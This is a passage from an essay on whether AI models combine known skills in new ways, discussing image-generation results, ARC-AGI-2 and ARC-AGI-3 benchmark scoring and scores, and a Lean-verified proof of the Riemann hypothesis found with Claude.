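|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | 33.0% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro, the best image model alone | 23.9% | 38.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% | 58.4% | 26.7% |

The rewritten prompts are good evidence for the weak version, since the image model more than doubled its score without extra practice. But rewriting didn't help with spatial prompts, and the triangular bulb is partly a spatial problem. Working out in words that the bulb should be a pyramid is useful only if the system can then draw one. GPT-6 Astra did better on spatial prompts by writing code that draws the picture, though its pictures were less attractive.

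Nobody outside the companies that train these models can check whether similar pictures were in the training data. There is probably no photograph of 23 dice adding up to 131, but the data could include many pictures of pyramid-shaped lamps.

### Puzzles without instructions

François Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation design tests that rely as little as possible on knowledge from training. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many of the rules combine several steps. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a puzzle takes people about five minutes on average. o3 scored 3%, and by November 2026, a year and a half later, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra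 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of this rise. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and when the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model correctly wrote that 3 stood for green, although the prompt didn't mention colours. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many such puzzles, perhaps including millions that AI systems generated. If so, a model could face a new combination of steps after extensive practice with the individual steps.

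ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics. *Schema* (2026) describes later levels as recombining these mechanics into harder puzzles. A player can therefore learn the parts before having to combine them, much as the middle version supposes. The test gives more weight to the later levels.

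ARC-AGI-3 is especially useful here because its scoring counts trials. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. The human figure comes from ten members of the public who play each game for the first time. The benchmark uses a result from around the middle of those who finish the level, such as third place out of four or five.

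| Actions the model used | Credit for the level |
|---|---|
| As many as the person | 100% |
| 19% more | About 70% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that pressing a key to see what happens counts as an action, and so does restarting a level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score isn't affected by the time a model spends reasoning or the programs it runs for itself. A model can therefore try out thousands of moves in its reasoning before it makes one.

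When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished every level using five times as many actions as a person would have scored about 4%, so Opus 4.6 must rarely have got past the opening levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

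If these models finished every level equally efficiently, a score of 70.3% would mean they took about 19% more actions than the person, and 79% would mean about 12% more. They may instead have matched people on most levels and failed a few. To score 100%, a model must finish every level and take about as few actions overall as the person, though a fast level can make up for a slow one.

The adapted setup makes the 100% harder to interpret. In earlier tests, researchers at Duke University built software to help Opus 4.6 play, which raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left the score at 0% on another. Some of the understanding in such a setup can come from the people who designed it, so the standard scores are better evidence of what the models can do themselves.

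Even the standard scores are the strongest evidence so far for the weak version on a new task. Methods that relied on trying actions did much worse in a 2025 preview contest. The winner used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58%. Models that reason now need almost as few trials as people, at least in small games with clear rules.

However, the count starts when the game does, so it leaves out what the models learned beforehand. The March models could also reason, but they failed. The difference by November was probably the training, which may have included practice on invented games of the same type. The 110 private games are meant to differ from the 25 public ones, so the models probably hadn't practised those particular combinations. People also start with years of experience of objects, walls and games, which the score doesn't count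 either.

### A proof that nobody had written

The clearest case of a correct combination that wasn't in the training data comes from mathematics. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). Lean accepts this only if each step follows from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. Every accepted proof is therefore a combination of known parts, although the proof may also define new concepts, as AM did when it defined primes.

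On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, so the original was more than 200 times as long as necessary.

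Claude's training data could have contained many of the ideas in the proof, but not the proof itself, because nobody had found one. A model can therefore combine what it knows in a way that no person had managed in 167 years. This further supports the modest form of the middle version, but not the full version, since Claude had already had a lot of practice with other mathematics and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work.

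The finished proof also can't show that Claude needed few trials, because it contains only the steps that worked. With Lean, a system can test a step, find out immediately that it fails and try another, as many times as its available computing power allows. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, counts every wrong move against the player.
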